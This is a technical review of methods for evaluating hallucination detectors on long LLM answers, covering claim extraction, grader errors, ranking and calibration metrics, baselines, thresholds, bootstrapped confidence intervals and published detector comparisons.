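Nobody has a precise rule for what counts as one claim. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a set of fact-checked ChatGPT answers, calls the choice subjective. Its guidelines tell annotators not to split "January 6, 2021" into one claim for the year and another for the day. Min and colleagues asked people to correct InstructGPT's claims, and those people split 18% of the claims further and merged 34%.

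The Varnholt biography's score depends on how the scorer divides the text. The biography has three sentences, each containing two claims. If the scorer labels whole sentences and requires support for everything in them, only the first passes and the score is 1/3. If it labels the six claims separately, the score is 3/6. If the extractor also produces "Munich is a city" and "The Karsee Bridge is a bridge", the grader will probably accept both, and the score rises to 5/8.

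Extractors can produce overlapping claims. From one sentence about Napoleon's last residence, SAFE produced four, beginning with "Longwood House is a place" and ending with its rank among the world's Napoleonic museums. Some newer pipelines filter out such repetition. Support rates can also differ widely between claims and sentences. Bouchard and colleagues found support for 72% of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, but for only 46% of the sentences.

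Splitting can also change what a statement means. FActScore's extractor leaves pronouns in place, so a grader may get "His notable film credits include The Game" without knowing who "his" refers to. *CREDENCE* (2026), which proposes another way to split claims, gives the example "Facebook post says series of 11 photos are from the 1918 flu pandemic". FActScore's method split this into two claims that put less emphasis on the post, so a grader might check whether the photos are genuine instead of whether the post made that claim.

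Sentences that connect facts are hard to split into separate claims. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence in which Chuck Norris's victory at a karate championship "solidified" his reputation. A scorer can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without establishing whether one strengthened the other. Leaving such sentences whole can lead graders to accept unsupported claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that graders tended to accept claims with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them.

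Some recent results suggest that splitting does not always help the grader. In *MiniCheck* (2024), dividing claims into two to four smaller ones barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialised graders, while multiplying the cost. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each small claim had its own evidence and reliable labels, but made no difference or did harm when the labels were noisy or the evidence was chosen for the claim as a whole. *ElementCheck* (2026) therefore keeps sentences whole and adapts the checking to their complexity.

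The harm may depend on how rigid the method is. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) reports that a fact-checking system broke short claims into fragments when it forced each claim into six slots (who, what, when and so on). The problem went away in a test of a FActScore-like method that produced as many claims as the text contained.

A detector that scores claims needs them whether or not they help the grader, so the practical question is how reliable a particular extractor is. Two of Bouchard and colleagues checked theirs by hand. They read 15 answers, three from the biographies and three from each of four other topics, and examined all 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted:

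| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the claim match the answer? | 409 of 410 |
| Can a reader understand it on its own? | 397 of 410 |
| Did the extractor miss any claims? | 3 missing |

This is reassuring for the texts they used, but the sample had only 15 answers and the study's own authors checked it. The questions asked for biographies or for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, and answers to these are easier to split than explanatory answers. Song and colleagues compared 200 claims from biographies with 200 from answers to "explain like I'm five" questions. The biography claims averaged 7 words and the others averaged 12. *TriQua* (2026) likewise treats LongFact as a harder test than biographies because LongFact answers contain more abstract concepts.

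The check also covered only the first step. A claim that matches the answer and makes sense on its own can still get the wrong label.

### When the source is silent

Many claims get the label "not supported" because the grader found nothing about them. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for evidence on 30 unsupported claims from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people. Three were true, including one that gave the title of a memoir Wikipedia didn't mention. With so small a sample, the share of such claims that are true could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

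Web search also leaves many claims undecided. Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims against up to ten Google results each. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and left 135 undecided. VeriScore labels both contradicted and undecided claims "not supported", so about 94% of those labels would reflect inconclusive evidence.

They then examined 15 of the undecided claims. Two were too vague to check. One could be decided from the full web page, though not from the search snippet. Further searches on the other 12 found only one weak contradiction. Reading whole pages, as the scorer by Fan and colleagues does, can therefore correct some labels but will leave many claims undecided.

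Changing the evidence source affects some labels more than others. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE and compared the number of claims given each label. The counts of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93 with those from the original version, but the counts of unsupported claims had a correlation of only 0.82. These correlations compare totals, so agreement on individual claims could be lower.

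Even if the source contains the answer, the grader may not receive it. Of 30 wrong labels ChatGPT gave in the FActScore study, 70% involved claims for which the five retrieved passages held no direct evidence. To reject a claim that an actor appeared in a film, for instance, a grader may need the whole article to see that it never mentions the film. Another 17% occurred because other passages distracted the grader from the right one. Bouchard and colleagues compared claims with the text of the Wikipedia article instead of selected passages, which makes the grader handle a longer text.

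Shared names cause a separate set of errors. Suppose a painter was also called Ilse Varnholt, and the generator confused her with the engineer. A scorer that searches the web could find support for "Ilse Varnholt was a painter" and accept it, even though the question was about the engineer. A scorer that reads only the engineer's article would reject the claim. If the question could refer to either woman, neither label would be clearly right. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* mentions D-FActScore, a variant built for such cases.

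### Lenient and harsh graders

A grader that has the right passage can still rely on associations it learned in training. One claim in the FActScore study was that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, while Wikipedia describes him as Canadian. LLaMA accepted the claim both with and without passages from Wikipedia. A consistency check that used LLaMA to compare the claim with sampled biographies also accepted it. Min and colleagues attribute all three mistakes to an association between the name and the nationality. This is a small example of a detector and a scorer sharing a bias. The word check, which used Wikipedia text in a different way, correctly rejected the claim.

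Errors like this also distort estimates of how often a generator is wrong. Let *e* be the true share of unsupported claims. If the grader wrongly accepts a share *m* of these and wrongly rejects a share *r* of the supported ones, the error rate it reports is

*e* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*) × *r*

Suppose a grader accepts 30% of unsupported claims (*m* = 0.3) and rejects 10% of supported ones (*r* = 0.1). It reports 16% of claims as unsupported when the true share is 10%, 25% when it is 25%, and 46% when it is 60%. The grader therefore overstates the error rate of a good generator and understates that of a poor one.

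Lage and Ostermann's results follow this pattern. On the original human-labelled biographies, Gemma's scores were 6.3 points too high for InstructGPT, the weakest generator, and 4.2 points too low for PerplexityAI, the strongest. A grader that wrongly accepts 22% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 14% of supported ones would come within a point of all three of Gemma's averages. This is a rough inference from three numbers, but it shows that averages can be only a few points off even when about one label in six is wrong. Olmo's scores were 11 to 25 points too high throughout, although it extracted claims well.

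*m* and *r* also vary with the material. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five graders on 11 datasets in which people had judged whether a document supported a statement. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a grader's accuracy on supported statements and on unsupported ones. On a set of expert questions, GPT-4 Turbo and a much smaller grader, Bespoke-7B, had the same balanced accuracy. But GPT-4 Turbo recognised 68% of supported statements and 53% of unsupported ones, while the figures for Bespoke-7B were nearly the reverse.

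Graders with similar accuracy can err in opposite directions when estimating a generator's error rate. On one set of dialogue summaries, all five graders had a balanced accuracy of 68% to 72%. GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the error rate of every summarising system, by as much as 12.9 percentage points, while two smaller graders overestimated it. The estimates were further off when the researchers graded whole summaries, failing any that contained an unsupported statement. GPT-4 Turbo's largest underestimate rose to 29.8 points.

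The two best graders also flagged different statements. On 5 of 14 test sets, they agreed on fewer than half of the statements that either one flagged. A detector could therefore look better or worse depending on which grader's labels it is validated against.

Godbole and Jia traced part of the problem to graders' tendency to accept statements that repeated phrases from the document and reject accurate paraphrases. In summaries and long answers, graders caught only about half of the unsupported statements that closely copied the source. If an article stated that Varnholt "designed the Karsee Bridge in 1931", a grader might accept the same statement with the wrong year. Splitting long documents into chunks caused further errors, because the evidence for some statements was spread across several chunks.

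The graders in that study are from 2024 or earlier, and the statements were mostly whole sentences, so the exact error rates don't apply to current scorers. The checking method still matters when the claims are smaller than a sentence. *MedScore* (2025) compared several ways of splitting medical answers into claims and found that changing how the scorer verified the claims greatly changed the factuality score.

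Researchers can correct a biased average if they have some human labels from the same kind of text. Many graders give each claim a score between 0 and 1 and accept it if the score is above 0.5. Godbole and Jia moved this threshold until one generator's estimated error rate matched the human one, then used the new threshold for the other generators. On one set of answers to web questions, the average error of the estimates fell from 14.4 points to 3.4. Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy instead raised the average error to 20.2. Matching the human rate makes wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out, so many individual labels can still be wrong even when the average is right.

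## Setting up the comparison: units, measures and baselines

Before comparing a detector's scores with a factuality scorer's labels, a researcher has to make several decisions that affect the result, starting with which claims the two tools evaluate.

### One list of claims or two

The simplest design gives the detector and the scorer the same list of claims. In the study by Bouchard and colleagues, a language model split each answer into claims once, and every claim then got both a confidence score and a label. Claims don't have to be matched across two lists, and a difference between two claim-level detectors can't come from how the answers were split.

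The drawback is that mistakes in the list affect both the detector and the scorer. Suppose the extractor garbles the sentence about Munich and the Karsee Bridge and produces "Ilse Varnholt designed a bridge in Munich". The generator never wrote that, so its other answers don't support it, and neither does the encyclopedia. The detector gives the claim low confidence and the scorer labels it "not supported". The comparison then counts this as a correctly detected hallucination, even though the extractor introduced the error. Such cases were rare in that study's hand check, but they could be more common in texts that are harder to split into claims.

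With separate claim lists, the detector and the scorer each use their own extractor, as they would in practice, but the researcher then has to match the lists. If the detector's list contains "studied in Munich" and the scorer's contains "studied in Munich from 1921", a label of "not supported" on the longer claim may be due to the year alone. Claims without a counterpart drop out of the comparison, and these are probably the hardest to split. A common list is the better default. Repeating the comparison on some answers with a different extractor shows how much the result depends on the list.

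The size of the units also needs checking. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) splits every extracted claim a second time, because the first pass often left several claims in one sentence. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* uses entities, such as names and dates, instead of claims. Entities suit detectors that read token probabilities or hidden states, because these belong to particular words. They are less suited to errors elsewhere in the sentence, such as "designed" where "inspected" would be correct.

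### Which claims to keep

Bouchard and colleagues excluded subjective claims, which no source can confirm or refute, from their claim-level evaluation. They kept all sentences in the sentence-level evaluation because one sentence often mixes fact and opinion. The two sets of results therefore come from slightly different material, which may explain a little of the gap between them.

Removing borderline cases is riskier. In *CLUE*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) scored "concepts", short phrases that a model extracts from several sampled answers. They labelled each concept by how strongly a reference answer entailed it, using a high cut-off for "entailed" and a low one for "hallucinated", and excluded everything in between. This removed the hard cases from the test and probably raised the measured performance. The same NLI classifier also produced the uncertainty scores and the labels, so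 the two were not independent.

A study also needs a rule for handling refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of detectors on short questions, counts them as hallucinations. Long-form studies usually exclude them because they contain no claims to check. If a generator refuses to write about obscure people, the remaining answers contain fewer errors and the test covers a narrower range of topics. A study should therefore report how many answers and claims it removed, and why.

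### Which topics and generators to use

Bouchard and colleagues chose the 100 entities with the longest Wikipedia articles in each of their four science and geography topics. Longer articles improve the labels because the scorer is less likely to reject a true claim just because the article omits it. But generators also tend to make fewer mistakes on well-documented topics. Bouchard and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for less-documented topics, where people may need a detector more.

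*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* added entities from real conversations between users and chatbots, which are closer to what people ask. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, used 500 rivers and 84 edible mushrooms as topics. Topics this narrow suit someone who wants a detector for one purpose, but they give little evidence of how it would perform on other subjects.

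The test also needs enough errors. If a generator gets 1% of claims wrong, as Fan and colleagues reported for GPT-5 models on LongFact, 100 answers with 25 claims each contain only about 25 errors. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a test of confidence scores on medical questions, reports AUROC only if there are at least five correct and five incorrect answers, but an AUROC from five errors would be very imprecise.

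Studies should report results separately for each generator. If a study pools claims from a strong and a weak generator, a detector can do well just by giving lower scores to the weak generator's claims.

### Measuring how well a detector ranks claims

The Varnholt biography now has both a confidence score and a label for every claim:

| Claim | Confidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| c1: civil engineer | 1.0 | supported |
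| c2: born in Lübeck | 0.8 | supported |
| c3: studied in Munich | 0.6 | not supported |
| c4: designed the Karsee Bridge | 0.4 | supported |
| c5: won the Halder Medal | 0.2 | not supported |
| c6: died in 1987 | 0.0 | not supported |

AUROC compares every supported claim with every unsupported one:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × ties) / (supported claims × unsupported claims)

The three supported and three unsupported claims form 3 × 3 = 9 pairs. Claims c1 and c2 score higher than all three unsupported claims, which makes six correct pairs. Claim c4 scores higher than c5 and c6 but lower than c3. Eight of the nine pairs are therefore in the right order, so AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

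AUROC gives every pair of hallucinated and sound claims the same weight, although a user may care mostly about a few claims at one end of the detector's ranking. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* therefore also reports the share of hallucinated entities a detector finds while wrongly flagging 10% of the sound ones. On one model's long answers, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.74 but found only 29% of the hallucinated entities at that false-positive rate.

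A detector's usefulness depends on how common errors are, which AUROC doesn't take into account. Suppose a detector finds 29% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct claims. If 30% of all claims are wrong, 55% of the flagged claims are errors. If only 5% are wrong, that share falls to 13%.

AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) depends on how common errors are. One common way to compute it is to sort the claims from highest to lowest confidence, calculate the share of claims so far that are supported each time you reach a supported claim, and average these shares. For the Varnholt biography, the shares are 1/1 at c1, 2/2 at c2 and 3/4 at c4, so AUPRC is 0.92. Random scores would give about 0.5 in a large collection where half the claims are supported.

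This chance level makes it hard to compare generators. In the biographies that Bouchard and colleagues tested, claim-response entailment had these results:

| Generator | Supported claims | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The detector ranked GPT-4o mini's claims better, but its AUPRC was higher for GPT-4o, where random scores would have reached about 0.79. Researchers who mainly want to find errors can instead compute AUPRC for the unsupported claims, ranking them from lowest to highest confidence, which would make the chance level for GPT-4o 0.21.

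Bakman and colleagues mainly use the prediction rejection ratio. They discard items step by step, starting with the most uncertain, and plot the accuracy of those that remain. The ratio rescales the area under this curve so that random discarding scores 0 and perfect discarding scores 1. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) found in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* that the ratio correlates almost perfectly with AUROC, so reporting both adds little.

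Evaluations should count high-confidence errors separately. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports the error rate among answers with a confidence of at least 0.9. The model Solar Decide had a higher AUROC than Kev 4B (0.81 against 0.78), but 10.8% of its high-confidence answers were wrong, compared with 3.0% of Kev 4B's. Kev 4B also had far fewer answers at that confidence, 199 of 1,273, compared with Solar Decide's 1,017.

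### Measuring calibration

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence *s* and the label *l*, where *l* is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ − *l*ᵢ)²

Lower is better. For the Varnholt biography the squares are 0, 0.04, 0.36, 0.36, 0.04 and 0, so the score is 0.80/6, or 0.13.

The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration, so a poor score doesn't show which is at fault. It also needs a baseline. If a share *p* of the claims is supported, assigning every claim a confidence of *p* gives a score of *p*(1 − *p*). For GPT-4o's biographies that is 0.79 × 0.21, or about 0.17. Claim-response entailment ranked the claims much better than chance, but its confidences were so poorly calibrated that it scored 0.19, slightly worse than the baseline.

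Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at calibration alone. The researcher sorts the claims into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its claims that are supported:

ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b/*N*) × |share supported in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|

Here *n*_b is the number of claims in the bin. ECE depends on the number of bins, especially in small samples. With a single bin, the Varnholt biography has an ECE of 0, because the average confidence and the share of supported claims are both 0.5. With two equal bins it is 0.13, and with ten it is 0.27. A study should therefore report the bins it used and use the same ones for every detector.

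PageRank, another way of scoring claims in a graph, ranked claims well but was very poorly calibrated. In the study by Bouchard and colleagues, it had an AUROC of 0.77 and an ECE of 0.71 on Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies. The PageRank scores of all the nodes in a graph add up to 1, so in a graph with a hundred nodes they average 0.01. Scores this small can't be used as probabilities without rescaling, but they can still be used to rank claims.

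Researchers can rescale a detector's scores with labelled data from outside the test set. This leaves AUROC unchanged if the mapping preserves the order of the scores. Replacing each score with the accuracy of its bin can change AUROC, because it creates ties and can reverse the order of bins. Amit and colleagues found that this binned method gave the lowest ECE but made the ranking worse. Comparing a rescaled detector's ECE with a raw detector's mostly tests the rescaling.

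### Measuring whole answers

Sometimes the question is which answers to trust. The researcher averages the confidence over the claims in each answer and compares it with the share of those claims that the scorer supports. If answer *k* has average confidence *x*ₖ and a share *y*ₖ of supported claims, the Pearson correlation is

*r* = Σₖ (*x*ₖ − x̄)(*y*ₖ − ȳ) / √(Σₖ (*x*ₖ − x̄)² × Σₖ (*y*ₖ − ȳ)²)

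where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all answers. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation. A few extreme answers can change it a lot. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it measures whether the more confident answers tend to be the more accurate ones, but it ignores how large the differences are. Neither measures calibration. Subtracting 0.3 from every score would leave both correlations unchanged.

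Averaging also hides how well the detector ranks the claims within an answer. If the detector reversed its scores for the Varnholt claims, from 0.0 for c1 up to 1.0 for c6, its average confidence would still be 0.5, the same as the share of supported claims. AUROC, however, would fall from 8/9 to 1/9.

Calibration tends to look better for whole answers than for single claims. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* scored each claim by Llama 3 8B by counting how many sampled biographies supported it. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 10.0% for single claims and 5.6% for whole answers, probably because scores that were too high and too low partly cancelled out.

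A detector can also score individual claims well but whole answers poorly. Betweenness centrality scores a claim by how many shortest paths in the graph pass through it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, its claim-level AUROC was 0.72, but its Pearson correlation for whole answers was −0.03. The method could help a user find doubtful claims, but not choose between biographies.

### Ranking across answers and within one answer

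Most published AUROCs pool the claims from all answers. Many of the pairs then compare a claim about one person with a claim about someone else, and a detector can order these correctly by recognising which person is obscure. In the following invented example, the detector gives every claim in an answer the same score:

| Subject | Confidence for every claim | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
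|---|---|---|---|
| Famous scientist | 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| Obscure engineer | 0.3 | 3 | 7 |

The 12 supported and 8 unsupported claims form 96 pairs. The detector orders 63 correctly, because nine supported claims about the scientist score higher than seven unsupported ones about the engineer. It gets 3 wrong and ties on the other 30, each of which pairs two claims from the same answer. AUROC is (63 + 15)/96, or 0.81, slightly above the best claim-level result that Bouchard and colleagues reported. Within each answer it is 0.5, so the detector can't help find the one error in the answer about the scientist.

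Amit and colleagues call the pooled version macro-AUROC. Their micro-AUROC compares only claims from the same answer. They tested models on synthetic tasks where the correct value of each part is known, and many had a micro-AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7.

Pooling matters even more in a large study. If 500 answers all have the same number of supported claims and the same number of unsupported claims, only one in 500 pairs of a supported and an unsupported claim comes from within a single answer. The pooled AUROC then barely measures whether the detector can find the errors in a given biography.

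The names "macro" and "micro" can cause confusion, and "pooled" and "within-answer" are clearer. In much of machine learning, "macro" means averaging separate results and "micro" means pooling the data. Amit and colleagues took their terms from *CLUE*, which does not define them. *CLUE* reports a macro-AUROC of 0.87 and a micro-AUROC of 0.80 on everyday explanatory questions. Under Amit and colleagues' definitions, its method ranked less well within an answer than on pooled data, but under the usual definitions it ranked better within an answer. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* uses "macro" in a third sense, for the calibration of whole answers.

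A study can combine within-answer results in two ways. Averaging the AUROCs of the answers gives each answer equal weight, while counting all within-answer pairs together gives more weight to long answers with many errors. In both cases, answers whose claims are all supported, or all unsupported, contribute nothing, so the study should report how many answers remain.

Within-answer AUROC is the right measure for a detector that highlights doubtful claims in a text someone is reading. Pooled AUROC suits a service that checks the least certain claims across thousands of answers, where recognising obscure topics is an advantage.

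### Simple baselines

A detector that samples ten extra answers should outperform methods that need almost no computation, such as measuring the length of the answer. *The Illusion of Progress* tested length on short questions, with a language model as the grader. For Mistral 7B, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for semantic entropy and 0.64 for perplexity. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of AI-written answers about chest X-rays, a model that used only length had an AUROC of 0.84. Adding confidence, question type and case category raised it to 0.86. Length did not work for narrow questions, where all the answers were short.

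For single claims, the equivalents are the number of words in the claim, the number of claims in the answer and the claim's position in the answer. Position is worth testing because the outputs Amit and colleagues studied were less accurate towards the end.

A researcher can also compare detectors among outputs of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this to compare a detector that uses a model's internal signals with a language model acting as judge. The internal-signal detector had the higher AUROC in all four length groups, at 0.96 to 0.98. The longest tenth of outputs included only 31 cases, too few to show which was better.

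Topic popularity is the natural baseline for pooled AUROC. The researcher gives every claim in an answer the same score, such as the number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page. The within-answer AUROC is then exactly 0.5, as in the invented example. If a detector's pooled AUROC is no higher than this baseline's, its samples may add no information beyond how well known the topic is. A test set that contains only entities with long articles covers a narrower range of popularity, which weakens the baseline without improving the detector.

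Asking the generator to state its confidence also takes little compute. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, Bouchard and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.65 for stated confidence and 0.79 for claim-response entailment, so the extra samples were worthwhile there. To score whole answers, they also compared the sampled texts directly, without splitting them. On GPT-4o's biographies, a standard text-similarity measure reached a Pearson correlation of 0.55 and claim-response entailment reached 0.56, so splitting the answers brought almost no gain in scoring them as a whole.

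Detectors that use hidden states need further checks. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends comparing them with simple linear probes and with naive classifiers that use features of the training set. It also recommends testing every detector on a different dataset from the one used to train or tune it.

When a study tries twenty detectors and reports the best one, that detector's score is partly due to luck. Chauhan and colleagues point this out about their own baseline, the single detector with the highest AUROC on the test data, which nobody could have picked in advance. This choice made their test stricter, because they were testing whether combinations of detectors could beat that baseline. If the best detector is the main result, choosing it this way overstates its performance. Researchers should choose the detector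 on one set of answers and report its performance on another.

### Choosing a threshold

A detector needs a threshold to flag claims, and choosing that threshold on the test data makes the detector look better than it is. Bouchard and colleagues tuned thresholds on half of the data from Llama 4 Maverick and tested them on the other half. They chose the threshold with the highest F1, which they appear to have computed for supported claims.

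On the science and geography questions, three very different claim-level detectors all had an F1 of about 0.84, which is about the same as accepting every claim. About 73% of the claims were supported, so accepting them all gives a precision of 0.73, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2 × 0.73/1.73, or about 0.84. Thresholds tuned on the biographies did almost as well, but they probably accepted nearly every claim, so this is weak evidence that they work on new topics. Computing F1 for the unsupported claims would avoid this problem, because a detector that flags nothing would score 0.

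Another approach is to decide what share of errors the detector should catch and choose the threshold that achieves this on separate data. Bakman and colleagues tested how well such thresholds carry over. For each target recall *r*\*, they measured the recall *r* on new questions and averaged the gap |*r*\* − *r*| over all targets from 0 to 1. They used trivia questions with short answers for the test. For Llama 3 8B, with three different sources of data for choosing the threshold, the average gaps in percentage points were:

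| Detector | Other trivia questions | Search-engine questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| P(True) | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |

Thresholds should therefore be set on questions like those the detector will face in use. The data should be split by topic rather than by claim, so that claims from a single biography, such as Varnholt's, are not used both to set the threshold and to test it.

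### How precise the result is

Claims from the same answer are not independent. If a generator confuses Varnholt with a painter, many of its claims will be wrong for the same reason, and the confidence scores for all of them are computed from the same sampled answers. A study with thousands of claims can therefore contain much less information than one with the same number of independent claims.

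For a simple average, such as the share of supported claims, clustering multiplies the variance by roughly

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of claims per answer and ρ is the correlation between claims from the same answer. The biographies by Llama 4 Maverick contained 7,972 objective claims from 500 questions, or about 16 each. If ρ were 0.1, the factor would be 2.5, and the claims would carry as much information as about 3,200 independent ones. The formula doesn't apply exactly to AUROC, but the problem is the same.

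The bootstrap handles this if the researcher resamples whole answers:

1. Draw 500 answers at random from the 500 in the study, allowing repeats, and keep all the claims of each.
2. Compute AUROC, or any other measure, on the result.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the values is the confidence interval.

If several generators answered the same questions and the study combines them, the researcher should draw questions and keep all the answers to each.

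*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025), which tests whether models were trained on particular books, shows how much confidence intervals can depend on the choice of unit. Its intervals for AUROC were very wide when it resampled books, of which it had few, and much narrower when it pooled the paragraphs. The two versions also measured slightly different things, since the book-level one averaged over each book's paragraphs first. Adding paragraphs from the same few books can't show how well the method would work on other books, just as adding claims about the same few people can't show how well a hallucination detector would work on claims about other people.

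To compare two detectors, the researcher should compute the difference between their AUROCs in each resample. Both detectors scored the same claims, so an unusually easy set of answers tends to raise both AUROCs, and the difference varies less than either one alone. The detectors' separate confidence intervals can therefore overlap even when one detector is reliably better.

Chauhan and colleagues instead split their data at random 25 times, with 70% for training and 30% for testing, and reported 95% confidence intervals across the splits. These intervals show how much the result depends on the split, but they can be too narrow for new topics because the splits reuse the same answers. This matters most for their mushroom questions, where about 2,700 claims per generator came from only 84 answers.

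## What published comparisons have found

Detectors that compare sampled answers rank supported claims above unsupported ones clearly more often than chance. The simple method of counting the answers that support a claim has published AUROCs of about 0.72 to 0.90 on biographies and 0.66 to 0.79 on science and general-knowledge questions. The ranking of detectors is less consistent across studies. For example, question-based scoring ranked first in one early comparison and last in a later one.

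### Early results on biographies

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy in 2024 on biographies written by GPT-4, using human labels. Their question-based detector did better than simpler methods, including asking the model whether each claim was true. Later studies mostly used automatic scorers and tested text from more models.

Zhang and colleagues compared LUQ's uncertainty scores with FActScore's results for six generators. They scored whole answers and measured the correlation between an answer's uncertainty and its share of supported claims. A useful detector should produce a negative correlation, and −1 would be perfect.

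| Generator | Average FActScore | LUQ | LUQ-Atomic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81% | −0.60 | −0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| Yi 34B | 56% | −0.74 | −0.80 |
| Tulu 2 70B | 47% | −0.78 | −0.84 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43% | −0.85 | −0.87 |
| Vicuna 33B | 43% | −0.72 | −0.76 |

LUQ-Atomic, which scores claims instead of sentences, did better for every generator. Zhang and colleagues note that the comparison may have favoured it, because LUQ-Atomic and FActScore both used ChatGPT to split the answers.

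The correlation was weakest for GPT-4, the most accurate generator. GPT-4 refused about 13% of the requests, mainly those about little-known people, and most of the biographies it did write were fairly accurate. That left even a good detector few differences in accuracy to find. For most of the other generators, accuracy rose and uncertainty fell as the subject became better known, so part of the correlation reflects the subject's fame.

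The study also had three annotators rate the sentences in 50 of Yi 34B's biographies, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with FActScore's. LUQ's correlation was −0.73 with FActScore and −0.69 with the human ratings, so the automatic labels made it look only slightly better. The choice of labels did change the ranking by Spearman correlation. LUQ came first against FActScore (−0.71, with −0.67 for an older method, SelfCheckNLI), but SelfCheckNLI was narrowly ahead against the human ratings (−0.69 to −0.68). Both leads are too small to mean much in a sample of 50 biographies.

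LUQ was accurate enough to help decide which questions to decline. When each generator skipped the 15% of questions with the highest uncertainty, GPT-3.5's average FActScore rose from 68% to 75% and Vicuna's from 43% to 48%.

Jiang and colleagues published their graph-based scores in the same year, and closeness centrality consistently did better than the other graph measures in their experiments. It was less dominant when other researchers tried it on new generators and topics.

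### Five generators and 900 questions

Bouchard and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of claim-level detectors. They asked five generators for 500 biographies and for facts about 400 science and geography topics, and drew ten extra answers to each question. Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked every claim against the subject's Wikipedia article and labelled it. Gemini was also one of the generators, but a second grader largely agreed with its labels. Each cell below gives the AUROC for biographies, then for science and geography.

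| Generator | Claim-response entailment | Best graph measure | Best question-based score | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 / 0.67 | 0.80 / 0.67 | 0.65 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.59 / 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.62 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.62 / 0.58 | 0.66 / 0.65 |
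| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.79 / 0.67 | 0.79 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.63 |

The best result in each of the ten settings lies between 0.67 and 0.80. Graph measures led on all the biographies, but never by more than 0.01, and the graph column shows the best of five measures, chosen after the results were known. With ten samples, a graph measure also needs about 31 extra model calls per question, compared with about 11 for claim-response entailment, and three times as many entailment checks. Claim-response entailment had the highest AUPRC in all ten settings, so it is the sensible default.

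The detector needs fewer than ten samples. Going from one sample to three raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, while going beyond five usually added less than 0.01.

How a detector treats claims that the samples omit made a bigger difference than the graph did. Plain entailment, which penalises these claims, did better than LUQ's formula and non-contradiction, which are more lenient. On GPT-4o mini's biographies, the AUROCs were 0.77 for plain entailment, 0.73 for LUQ's formula and 0.69 for non-contradiction. Claims that a generator rarely repeats are therefore more likely to be labelled "not supported", though some of those labels may only reflect gaps in Wikipedia.

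Sentences were harder to score than claims. The best AUROC for sentences in any setting was 0.72, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro's science answers no method got above 0.57. One reason is that a sentence fails if any part of it lacks support.

### Scoring whole answers and removing claims

For whole answers, the best correlation between average confidence and the share of supported claims was 0.60 to 0.74 on biographies, depending on the generator, and 0.37 to 0.62 on science and geography. Based on the squared correlations, a linear fit to average confidence explains 36% to 55% of the variation in the share of supported claims for biographies and 14% to 38% for science and geography.

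The order of the detectors also changed. Claim-response entailment had a correlation of 0.70 on Llama 4 Maverick's biographies but 0.09 on its science answers. A question-based score reached 0.48 on the same answers and was the best method for three of the five generators, even though question-based scores were the weakest at ranking single claims.

Omissions might explain part of this. When a prompt asks for "some facts" about a mountain, each sampled answer can include different true facts, and entailment then gives all of them low scores. The best question-based score depends only on contradictions between answers to the same question, so omissions don't affect it. If omissions were the whole explanation, the sampled answers should have varied more in content on science than on biographies, but for four of the five generators they varied less. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that averaging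 compounds the noise in the claim scores. Correlations would also be low and unstable if the answers were similar in accuracy.

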